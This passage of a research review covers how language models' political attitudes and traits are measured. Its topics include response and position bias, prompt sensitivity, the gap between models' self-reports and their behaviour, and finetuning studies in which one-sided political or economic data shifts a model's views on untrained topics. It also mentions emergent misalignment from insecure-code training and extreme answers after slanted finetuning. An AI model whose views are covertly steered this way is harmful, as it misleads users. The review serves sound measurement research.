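The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains that reliability for people usually means consistency across a population, while for models researchers often check whether one model's answers are consistent across repeated trials, prompts or languages. The 17 models were acceptably consistent when the researchers reworded items slightly, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options.

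Scores on different scales, such as racism and sexism, correlated in the directions that theory predicts. The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in these tasks. For sexism and racism, models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias.

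The racism and sexism scores could be correlated because models have a general trait of prejudice, or because some companies have trained their models more thoroughly than others to reject offensive statements. The second explanation fits the behavioural results better, since a model can learn to disagree with a sexist sentence without learning to write equal reference letters for men and women.

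### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail on models because they cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about behaviour known to vary between models, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. The items covered 12 candidate dimensions, each with 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses.

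The statements describe tendencies, not feelings. One is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras avoided statements that would have a model admit to a fault, and words such as "always" and "never", which tend to produce uniform answers.

He gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, in a fresh conversation each time. He used half the runs to find the factors and the other half to check them, and weighted the runs so that each model counted as one respondent. An automatic rule for choosing the number of factors suggested 19, many of them small and apparently due to the method. After comparing solutions with five to nine factors, he kept five, measured by 100 of the 240 statements:

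- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging.
- *Deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness*: caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness*: original, confident and opinionated answers.
- *Verbosity*: adding disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers.

The factors were nearly the same in both halves of the runs, with φ at least 0.957. So 15 runs are enough to describe these 25 models, but more runs of them cannot show that other models would produce the same factors. Any 25 models can differ along at most 24 independent dimensions, so the answers to 240 statements must overlap heavily. Contreras also repeated the analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. Most factors changed little, but φ for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. The overall fit was also poor, with a comparative fit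 index of 0.65 even when items could load on several factors.

To compare self-description with behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, sampled five answers to each from each of 25 models, and had three of those models judge the resulting 2,500 answers. No judge rated answers from its own developer's models. He also recruited 151 people, who rated 300 of the answers.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
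|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| *Average* | *0.09* | *0.13* | *0.51* |

People and model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted the human ratings (average correlation 0.09, 95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18). For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. Self-descriptions of verbosity predicted the human ratings somewhat better, but they did not predict how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12).

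Noise in the ratings caps these correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, and 25 models are too few to measure any one correlation precisely. A modest relationship on a single factor therefore remains possible. The format of the questions may also explain part of the gap, because even statements and scenarios written for the same dimension ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07).

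This matters for finetuning because a consistent shift across questionnaire items could be a change in how the model describes itself, with little change in its essays or advice. Two of the factors could also be mistaken for political ideology. For example, if models differ in how willing they are to give any opinion, answers to many political statements will vary together across models, and a researcher might label the resulting factor ideology.

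### How well models predict people's attitudes

Models are much better at predicting how people's attitudes go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans to rate 64 statements on subjects from guns to the climate. They then gave GPT-4o one statement with a person's answer and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They repeated this for every ordered pair of statements and all five possible answers, 20,160 prompts in total, to estimate how strongly GPT-4o associated each pair.

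GPT-4o's estimated correlations closely followed those in the human survey, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns were bad for society (0.58), although the two statements share few words. For pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings, the correlation between the two sets was still 0.72, so word similarity explains only a small part of the result.

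However, GPT-4o made the associations too strong, with many of its estimates near −1 or 1. Part of the exaggeration probably comes from the method. Real people who give the same answer about guns give a range of answers about the climate, which weakens the correlation. GPT-4o, set to almost no randomness, gave one best guess about the climate answer for each answer about guns. If those guesses rise steadily from 2 to 4 as the answers about guns rise from 1 to 5, the correlation is close to 1, however much real people's answers vary around the guesses.

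Predicting a particular person's views is harder. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) gave nine small open-weight models information about users of a debate website and asked which side the users took in later debates. On a scale where guessing scores about 50, the models averaged 50.5 with no information, 56.5 with the user's earlier positions, and 57.8 with both earlier positions and demographic details. The best model reached 63.5. In politics and religion, adding earlier positions to demographic details improved predictions only a little.

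Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, tested whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. They used choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had made between pairs of policy proposals, and had models from three open-weight families simulate each person choosing between the same pairs. They placed the real and simulated people on a map according to their choices. In the main comparisons, the variance among simulated people was 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of that among real people, so the simulated group was at most about a third as wide.

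The compression is compatible with GPT-4o's exaggerated correlations, because a correlation does not depend on how far apart people's answers are. If one simulated person answers 2.9 to two questions and another answers 3.1 to both, the answers correlate perfectly, though the two people barely differ. Simulated people can therefore be both too similar to each other and too consistent in their politics. When Qwen3-32B was given each Chilean's position on a left-right scale, its choices revealed that person's side 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for the real people's choices.

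This political structure depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt left out the person's position on the left-right scale, the models' choices no longer indicated which side the person was on. At first, the prompt gave this position only as a number, without labelling the scale. In Chile, the way proposals divided left from right in Qwen3-32B's answers then correlated at −0.44 with the way they did among real people, so the model had the sides partly reversed. After the researchers labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to 0.41, but the simulated people still varied far too little.

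### How knowledge of correlations could guide spread

A model can know how people's attitudes correlate without having correlated attitudes itself, just as a pollster can know that Americans who oppose gun control tend to oppose abortion without holding either view. GPT-4o's task was about someone else and did not involve its own answers on guns and the climate.

The knowledge could still affect finetuning. A language model first learns to predict text by many writers, and the opening of a text is evidence about what its writer will say later. Two hundred pro-market answers are likewise evidence about what else their writer would say. Training could make the model reproduce these answers by changing only what it writes about economics, or by making it write more like someone who would give them. In the second case, the correlations it has learned would determine which other answers changed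 and in which direction. This is one way the ideological identity suspected by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat could arise.

Researchers could test this idea by adapting Ma and Powell's method. Before finetuning, they would have the base model predict how a supporter and an opponent of pro-market policies would each answer every non-target item. Suppose it predicts that the supporter would score 1.2 points higher on longer prison sentences, 0.6 higher on relaxing environmental rules and the same on jigsaw puzzles. If the learned associations guide the spread, finetuning on economics should shift the model's own answer on prison sentences about twice as far as its answer on environmental rules, and should not change its answer on puzzles. The best test items would share little wording with the training data, since similar wording could be enough to change the model's answers.

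The predicted order and direction of the changes would be more trustworthy than the predicted sizes, because GPT-4o exaggerated the associations. The Chilean reversal is also a reason to ask for the predictions in several wordings. Even an accurate forecast would not show whether the model has one political trait or many separate associations between pairs of opinions.

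## Wording experiments: items whose answers depend on phrasing, order and format

A change in a model's answers after finetuning is evidence about its attitudes only if the answers depend on what the items are about. But answers also depend on an item's phrasing, the order of its options and the format of the reply. A wording experiment changes one of these and keeps the subject the same. Response bias is especially troublesome because it shifts many answers at once and so can look like a general trait.

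### Separating a trait from response bias

Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and the trait position θᵢ is on the same scale as the answers. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias bᵢ is the same for every item, and εᵢⱼ is random error. A respondent with a trait position of 4 and no bias should answer 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. With a bias of 0.5, the expected answers are 4.5 and 2.5.

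The trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction, so a respondent's averages are enough to separate them. If F is the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R is the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any flipping, then

estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

For the biased respondent, half the difference is 1, which gives a trait position of 4. Half the sum is 3.5, which gives a bias of 0.5.

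The correlation ρ between F and R across a group of respondents indicates whether they differ more in the trait or in response bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in response bias, because F and R then rise together. When random error is small, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents. This share ranges from zero when ρ is −1 to 100 per cent when ρ is +1.

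### Trait and bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 instruments to 56 models, 46 with open weights and ten proprietary. Five of the instruments were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Each model counted as one respondent and saw each item in a fresh conversation. The comparison data came from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

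On the five personality scales, F and R correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 among people but at +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Response bias therefore accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models. Five models each gave the same number for every item, but the correlations among the remaining models were still +0.55 to +0.74.

The usual reliability figures do not reveal this problem. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. A political questionnaire on which agreement always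 indicates a right-wing view would probably look very reliable when given to many models, whether or not they had political positions.

Behavioural tasks have the same weakness. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that simply prefers B will appear to like risk. The models were more biased on the risk instruments than on the personality scales, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that personality questionnaires may be more common in training data.

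More capable models were less biased, but still showed some bias. Among the open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), bias was only weakly related to size, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The average absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Some models favoured the top of the scale and others the bottom, so a general tendency to agree with users is unlikely to explain the bias. A model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so across questionnaires and tasks, so researchers should estimate it from items in the same format as the ones they want to correct.

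These results are limited evidence about finetuning. Meyer and colleagues did not compare any model before and after finetuning. They tested each model's default behaviour, with no randomness in its answers, on instruments that covered personality and risk, not politics. The 81 to 90 per cent figure describes differences between models, and it is high partly because the models' trait estimates were close together. A particular finetune could shift the trait a lot and the bias hardly at all. The study is a good reason to check every shift for response bias, but it doesn't show how much of a given shift is bias.

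### A rightward shift that is mostly agreement

To see how the check works on the six-statement questionnaire, suppose that finetuning on pro-market economics moves the model 0.2 units to the right on the trait and also raises its agreement with any statement by 0.4 points.

| Statement | Base answer | Change due to trait | Change due to bias | Finetuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits (target) | 2.70 | +0.22 | +0.40 | 3.32 |
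| Rents (target) | 3.10 | +0.18 | +0.40 | 3.68 |
| Sentences | 2.40 | +0.12 | +0.40 | 2.92 |
| Environment | 2.60 | +0.08 | +0.40 | 3.08 |
| Puzzles | 3.80 | 0 | +0.40 | 4.20 |
| Rehabilitation (reverse-keyed) | 3.60 | −0.12 | +0.40 | 3.88 |

A researcher who used only the first four statements would find that answers moved right by an average of 0.55 points, of which 0.40 is bias. Answers on the target topic rise by an average of 0.60 and those on sentences and environment by 0.50, so the spillover ratio appears to be 0.83. Without the bias, these changes would be 0.20 and 0.10, and the ratio would be 0.5. A uniform bias pulls the ratio towards 1, which makes the training seem to spread more evenly than it did.

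Flipping the rehabilitation answer and adding it to the average reduces the apparent shift only to 0.38. Of that, 0.24 is still bias, because four forward-keyed statements outweigh one reverse-keyed statement.

The two estimators do better with the statements on sentences and rehabilitation, whose loadings are equal in size. Before finetuning, the answers are 2.40 and 3.60. Half their sum is 3.00, which gives an estimated bias of zero. After finetuning, the answers are 2.92 and 3.88, and half their sum is 3.40, so the estimated bias is 0.40. Half the difference between the two answers rises by 0.12, from −0.60 to −0.48, and dividing that rise by the loading of 0.6 recovers the trait shift of 0.2 units. The puzzles statement independently gives the same estimate of the bias.

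The method depends on pairing statements with loadings of similar size, because Meyer and colleagues' equation treats all items as equally sensitive to the trait. If the trait moved by one unit with no change in bias, the answers on rehabilitation and profits would change by −0.6 and +1.1. Pairing these two statements and taking half the sum would then indicate a bias of 0.25 that doesn't exist. Where the loadings differ, regressing the changes on the loadings is safer. For the table above, the regression recovers both the trait shift (a slope of 0.2) and the bias (an intercept of 0.40).

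### Biases towards "yes" and "no"

Yes-or-no questions can also bias models towards answering "no". Braun gave five models nine tasks based on legal texts, in English, German and Polish. In English, replacing a choice between two named options with a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. The evidence is weaker for questions that asked whether the model disagreed, where "no" meant the first option instead of the second. Four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral version, which Braun interprets as a bias towards "no" regardless of its meaning. But all five answered "no" less often than they had picked the first option, which is the comparison that keeps the meaning the same. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

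A larger test suggests that whether a model is biased toward "yes" or "no" depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who "must be at the party" will probably be there. Each question has a correct answer, so bias can be measured as accuracy where "yes" is correct minus accuracy where "no" is correct. It ranged from +0.84 for a small Qwen model to −0.66 for a small Gemma model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25. A researcher therefore has to measure the bias of the base model and of each finetune, rather than apply one correction to all models.

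The same experiment suggests that a researcher who writes a reverse-keyed item by inserting "not" into a political statement may be measuring how the model handles negation. "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" have the same literal meaning, but the second can also sound like an invitation to agree. Average accuracy was 52 per cent with the first wording and 34 per cent with the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79 to 18 per cent. Hasan and colleagues had switched off written reasoning where the models allowed it, and models that reason first might do better.

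But poor handling of negation does not explain Meyer and colleagues' results. When they dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contained negation, the correlations between F and R changed by at most 0.08.

### Prompts and the Political Compass Test

Much of the early work on models' politics used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, and ten of those studies used prompts designed to force a choice. The models they tested are now old, but their experiment is still a useful guide to what can go wrong.

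Without a prompt that forced a choice, all ten models often failed to pick an option. Even the most compliant model failed on about a quarter of the propositions. Most of the invalid replies the researchers examined argued for both sides. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made some models answer and others stop answering. A score from a forced test therefore describes only what a model does under that kind of pressure.

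Small changes to the question also changed the answers. Röttger and colleagues kept the propositions the same but asked for the model's opinion in ten different ways, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view". Two of these versions put GPT-3.5 at positions further apart on the quiz's two axes than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the quiz's own chart. For 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under at least one phrasing and disagreed under another. Mistral 7B did so for 14. The contradictions clustered in certain propositions, so some items are much more sensitive to wording than others.

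The researchers then asked for open answers, for example a blog post taking a clear stance on the proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the open one. No proposition changed in the other direction.

On the economic axis, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70 per cent of Mistral's were from left to right. Röttger and colleagues describe the open answers as generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But if every switch is from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depends entirely on how agreement with the proposition is scored. A stronger tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format could therefore produce this apparent shift without any difference in political position.

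Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, also tested the effect of finetuning. The "factors" in the title are experimental influences, such as the prompt, not latent factors. They finetuned four small open-weight models on eight datasets. Each of four tasks, such as summarisation and question answering, had one politically neutral dataset and one with strong political content. They gave the test to the base and finetuned models using the ten prompts from Röttger and colleagues and several sampling settings, which produced 2,693 completed tests.

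The prompt significantly affected the economic and social scores of all four models. Finetuning did too, except for Falcon's economic score. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of finetuning also depended on the prompt, so researchers using different prompts could measure different amounts of spread in the same finetuned model. Sampling settings had little effect.

Most surprisingly, the political content of the data seemed to make no difference. Across four models, four tasks and two scores, neutral data changed the score significantly in 26 of 32 cases and political data in 24. Kamal and colleagues found similar results with another political quiz, 8 Values.

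This is strong evidence that shifts after political finetuning should be compared with shifts after neutral finetuning. It is weaker evidence that the two have equal effects, because counting significant changes ignores their size and direction. On the classification task, for example, the change in Gemma's social score was only marginally significant with neutral data (p = 0.04) but highly significant with political data (p below 10⁻¹²).

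Political subject matter also need not have a consistent slant, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that one-sided economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The researchers had to discard a whole test whenever a finetuned model could not answer some of its questions, so the remaining scores may leave out the cases where finetuning disrupted the answers most.

### Survey questions under different framings

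Better items are still sensitive to wording. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since updated with models from early 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues used 46 questions from a large American election survey. In their standard prompt, they told each model to pretend to be a US voter. They also tested three rewordings of this instruction, a prompt without it, and a prompt in which they asked the model to answer as a language model.

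The table shows how well the answers agreed with those under the standard prompt, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Voter instruction reworded | No instruction to pretend | Answering as a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
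| Grok 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| *Average of 33 models* | *0.77* | *0.72* | *0.62* |

The newer models in the table were less consistent than GPT-4o, so this problem has not disappeared as models improved. If a model supports half the proposals, a kappa of 0.55 means it changes its answer on almost a quarter of them. The average also overstates the models' consistency, because it excludes those that gave usable answers to fewer than half the questions under any framing.

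A model can have a low kappa because it switches sides or because it fails to take one. When GPT-5.4 answered as a language model, it still took a side on nearly every question, so it must have switched sides on many. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B was inconsistent mostly because it failed to take a side. Its kappa was 0.31 overall, but 0.84 on the 61 per cent of questions where the comparison was possible.

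Aldahoul and colleagues consider their main conclusions broadly robust to these changes. That is plausible for a model's approximate place among voters and politicians, since switches in opposite directions partly cancel out. A study of spread needs more precision, because the relevant shift may be only a few tenths of a point on one topic. At the least, it should use the same framing before and after finetuning.

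### Position bias

A model may favour the option that comes first, or the one labelled "A", regardless of its content. Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers for a set of mostly older models. On the 2022 survey questions, the agreement between orders was 0.97 for GPT-4o, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.53 for Mistral Nemo. It was −0.01 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B, so that model's answers in one order did not predict its answers in another. Repeating the questions with the answers in the same order gave a median agreement above 0.95 across models, which shows that stable answers can still depend on position.

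Suppose a model has no preference between supporting and opposing a policy but picks the first option 60 per cent of the time. It will appear to support the policy 60 per cent of the time if "support" comes first and 40 per cent if it comes second. Asking in both orders and averaging gives the correct 50 per cent, but takes twice as many queries. If finetuning then strengthens the preference for the first option to 70 per cent, a test with only one order will show a ten-point shift that has nothing to do with the policy. Averaging doesn't help if the model always picks the first option, because every item will then come out at 50 per cent.

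With rating scales, researchers can reverse the scale on half the items, which takes less work than rewriting them. A preference for high numbers then pushes half the answers towards agreement and half away from it. Meyer and colleagues propose this as a way to separate bias from the trait, but have not tested it. In their experiments, reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem, because a preference for one end of the scale still pushes all the answers in the same direction.

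### Social desirability

Reverse-keyed items do not always remove the effect of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good, because it can imitate a trait exactly. A model that favors kind-sounding answers will reject longer prison sentences and endorse rehabilitation, just as a left-leaning model would. If finetuning on dry economics texts weakens this tendency, agreement might rise by 0.3 on the prison statement and fall by 0.3 on the rehabilitation statement. Half the difference between these changes is 0.3 and half their sum is zero, so the estimators attribute the whole change to the trait. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about personality, where it is desirable to appear agreeable and not neurotic.

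To distinguish a shift to the right from a weaker concern with sounding kind, researchers need items on which the right-wing answer is the pleasant-sounding one. "Parents should be free to choose the school that suits their child" might work in countries where school choice is a conservative cause. A model that has moved to the right should agree more with this statement too, while one that has only become less concerned with sounding kind should agree as much as before or less. This also requires an extra round of ratings, from people or other models, to establish how desirable each answer sounds.

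### Open answers and the models that grade them

Open answers are closer to ordinary use and avoid biases towards a number or an option label, but they need a judge to score them. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each text agreed with the proposition, and its decisions matched human labels in 99 to 100 per cent of cases when checked on 200 texts. That task is relatively easy, though. The judge's own bias has more room to affect the score when it places an essay on a scale from left to right, as in the study of pro-market economics.

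If the judge places every text 0.05 too far to the left, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts the base model's score from the finetuned model's. The error remains if it depends on something that finetuning changes, such as style. Suppose finetuning makes the model's prose drier and more academic, and the judge associates that style with conservative economists. The judge might then place the base model's texts 0.05 too far left and the finetuned model's 0.05 too far right. The apparent shift would be 0.10 too large, almost a third of the 0.32 shift reported for criminal justice.

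A judge with high overall accuracy can still create an apparent shift if its few errors all go the same way. The human labels used to check it should therefore cover texts from both the base and the finetuned model, and the labellers should not know which model wrote each text. Using judges from several developers also helps, unless they all share the same bias.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) combined open answers with several other remedies in *Only a Little to the Left*, which gives an idea of the work involved. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and established surveys of values, and used GPT-4 to write a reworded version of each statement and a version expressing the opposite political view. Combining these three versions with ten ways of introducing the statement gave 30 variants of each, and they put every variant to 11 models three times.

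Their score has the same structure as the half-difference estimator. They subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, separately for right-wing and left-wing statements. The score is the right-wing result minus the left-wing result, divided by two, and ranges from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 80 per cent of right-wing statements and 60 per cent of left-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, gets (0.6 − 0.2)/2, or +0.2. A model that agrees with everything gets zero. Half the sum of the two results would measure how readily a model agrees, which is 0.4 for the first model and 1 for the second.

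With this score, models trained as assistants generally leaned left under all the introductions, while the scores of models without such training varied much more. One version of Llama 2 came out moderately left-wing or strongly right-wing, depending on the introduction.

One of the researchers checked all 178 rewritten statements, and GPT-4 redid two. A standard classifier scored the open answers poorly, so the team labelled 1,320 answers by hand to train a better one and another 264 to test it. They then discarded about a third of the data because the classifier was not confident enough. The discarded answers were probably more hedged than the rest, in which case the remaining ones would make the models look more opinionated than they are.

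Writing true opposites is also difficult. One original statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Its counterpart is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament. A respondent who opposes strongmen but sees no need for cohesion could reject both. Balanced keying corrects for a uniform tendency to agree, but less well when the two statements are not exact opposites.

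### Many paraphrases of one item or many items

Answers depend on phrasing, but asking one good item in a hundred ways, like running it more times, can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. A researcher can quantify this by extending Gilbert and colleagues' standard error to treat wording as a variance component, meaning one of several sources of variation in the results.

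Suppose a study has I items with P paraphrases each, and asks every paraphrase once before and once after finetuning. The standard error of the average shift is then

standard error = √(σ²_item / I + σ²_wording / (I × P) + σ²_run / (I × P))

Here σ_item is how much the true shift varies between items, σ_wording is how much it varies between paraphrases of the same item, and σ_run is the random variation in a single before-and-after comparison. The table uses invented values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. Every design in it uses 100 questions per model.

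| Items | Paraphrases of each | Standard error | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.40 | ±0.79 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.19 | ±0.37 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.11 | ±0.21 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.08 | ±0.16 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |

If the average shift is 0.3, the study with one item can't distinguish it from zero. Increasing the number of paraphrases from 100 to a million would reduce the margin of error only from 0.79 to 0.78. Twenty items with five paraphrases each would be enough to detect the shift.

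Using 100 items with one wording each gives the smallest error, but the researcher can't tell whether the shifts vary because of the subject or the phrasing. With two paraphrases per item, the researcher can estimate how much each contributes, though the margin of error is slightly larger. The researcher can also find the items whose answers depend most on wording and rewrite or drop them before the main experiment. Dropping them after seeing the finetuned model's answers would let the researcher choose the result.

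The formula assumes that each paraphrase affects only its own item. An instruction that appears with every item, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition", affects them all, so adding items doesn't average out its effect. To account for this, add σ²_instruction, the variance in the measured shift between instructions, divided by the number of instructions, under the square root. If the standard deviation between instructions is 0.2, the standard error with 100 items and a single instruction is 0.21 instead of 0.07. Dividing the items evenly among ten instructions reduces it to 0.09 without asking more questions.

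## Finetuning experiments: how far attitudes move on untrained topics

Several research groups have finetuned a model on one subject and then questioned it about others. Experiments on political subjects began in 2024. Interest grew in 2025, when researchers found that models finetuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

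### Training on one political topic and testing five others

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question. They finetuned GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Llama-2-7B, both now old, on one side of one topic at a time. Each finetuned model then answered questions on all six topics, and GPT-4 labelled the answers left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

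The changes were large. For example, training on right-wing answers about race moved GPT-3.5's average on the economy from −0.78 to +0.84. GPT-3.5's spillover ratios after right-wing training, calculated from the label shares that Chen and colleagues publish, run from 0.66 for the model trained on the economy to 1.37 for the one trained on science. The science ratio is above 1 because GPT-4 labelled only 35 per cent of the right-leaning science answers in the training data as right-wing, so the target topic had little room to move. Left-wing training distorts the ratio even more. GPT-3.5 already scored −0.82 on race, and further training on left-wing answers about race could lower that by at most 0.18, which results in a ratio of 2.2.

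The table avoids this problem by comparing changes on the same test questions. For each test topic, it shows the average change after right-wing training on the other topics, divided by the change after right-wing training on the topic itself. The questions' loadings cancel in this ratio if only one trait moved.

| Topic tested | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 88% | 32% |
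| Economy and inequality | 90% | 67% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95% | 66% |
| Immigration | 91% | 16% |
| Race | 96% | 72% |
| Science | 90% | 28% |

GPT-3.5 ended up at nearly the same right-wing position on every topic, whichever topic it was trained on. This would happen if the training had changed a general trait. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to answer from a distinct political position, and a model that has to pick a side may well pick the same one each time. Chen and colleagues also kept test questions that touched on two topics, though they removed such questions from the training data.

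A single trait explains Llama-2-7B's results less well. Right-wing training on guns moved the model by 0.93 on the economy and 0.44 on gender, while training on immigration moved it by 0.48 on the economy and 0.70 on gender. Neither the economy nor gender was a training topic, and a single trait cannot reverse which of the two moved more. With about 1,000 test questions per topic, sampling error is too small to explain the reversal, but differences between training runs might, since each figure comes from a single run.

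Response bias can't explain these results, because left-wing and right-wing training pushed open-ended answers to the same questions in opposite directions. A retreat into neutrality can't explain them either, since most of GPT-3.5's left-wing answers on the economy became right-wing. To check whether the models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan, Chen and colleagues gave the finetuned models the Political Compass Test and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. Right-wing training still moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, but it moved Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34.

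A hundred left-wing answers about gender were enough to move Llama-2-7B close to the extreme left on race and the economy. A thousand slanted answers still had a substantial effect when mixed with 52,000 ordinary ones. However, the ordinary answers alone moved the model somewhat to the left, so part of any shift in such a mixture does not come from the slanted data. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar spread from political finetuning and looked for the neurons responsible.

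### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues tested whether respectable-looking data would have the same effect as the openly political opinions Chen and colleagues trained on. They wrote three sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, one right-leaning and pro-market, one left-leaning and one balanced, all in academic prose. They then finetuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, with four passes through the data.

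A judge model scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift is a move to the right. The "generalisation breadth" is the range of categories with a significant average shift.

| Category | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
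| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| *Average of the ten* | *−0.20* | *+0.19* | *−0.05* |
| *New economics questions* | *−0.23* | *+0.26* | *−0.04* |

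The paper's headline averages are slightly smaller, at −0.19 and +0.17. Answers on everyday topics such as holidays and food also shifted, but by less.

Data that a company might use had similar effects. Sixty-two questions about business and finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, shifted the model by an average of −0.14 or +0.13, depending on the slant of the answers. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, in the style of a human resources consultant concerned with diversity, shifted it by +0.15. One advises against ordering everyone back to the office, partly because of the burden on carers and disabled staff.

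Some answers were much more alarming than the averages suggest. Graham and colleagues asked the models "What do you think about…?" for eight groups and topics, including immigrants and gay marriage. A judge rated 28 per cent of the right-leaning economics model's answers as extreme, and none of the base or balanced models' answers. On 85 prompts, many of them leading, designed to elicit far-right views, the balanced model scored as high for extremity as the right-leaning one (0.28 each, against 0.09 for the base model). The leading prompts therefore seem to measure a model's willingness to go along with a user as much as its political position.

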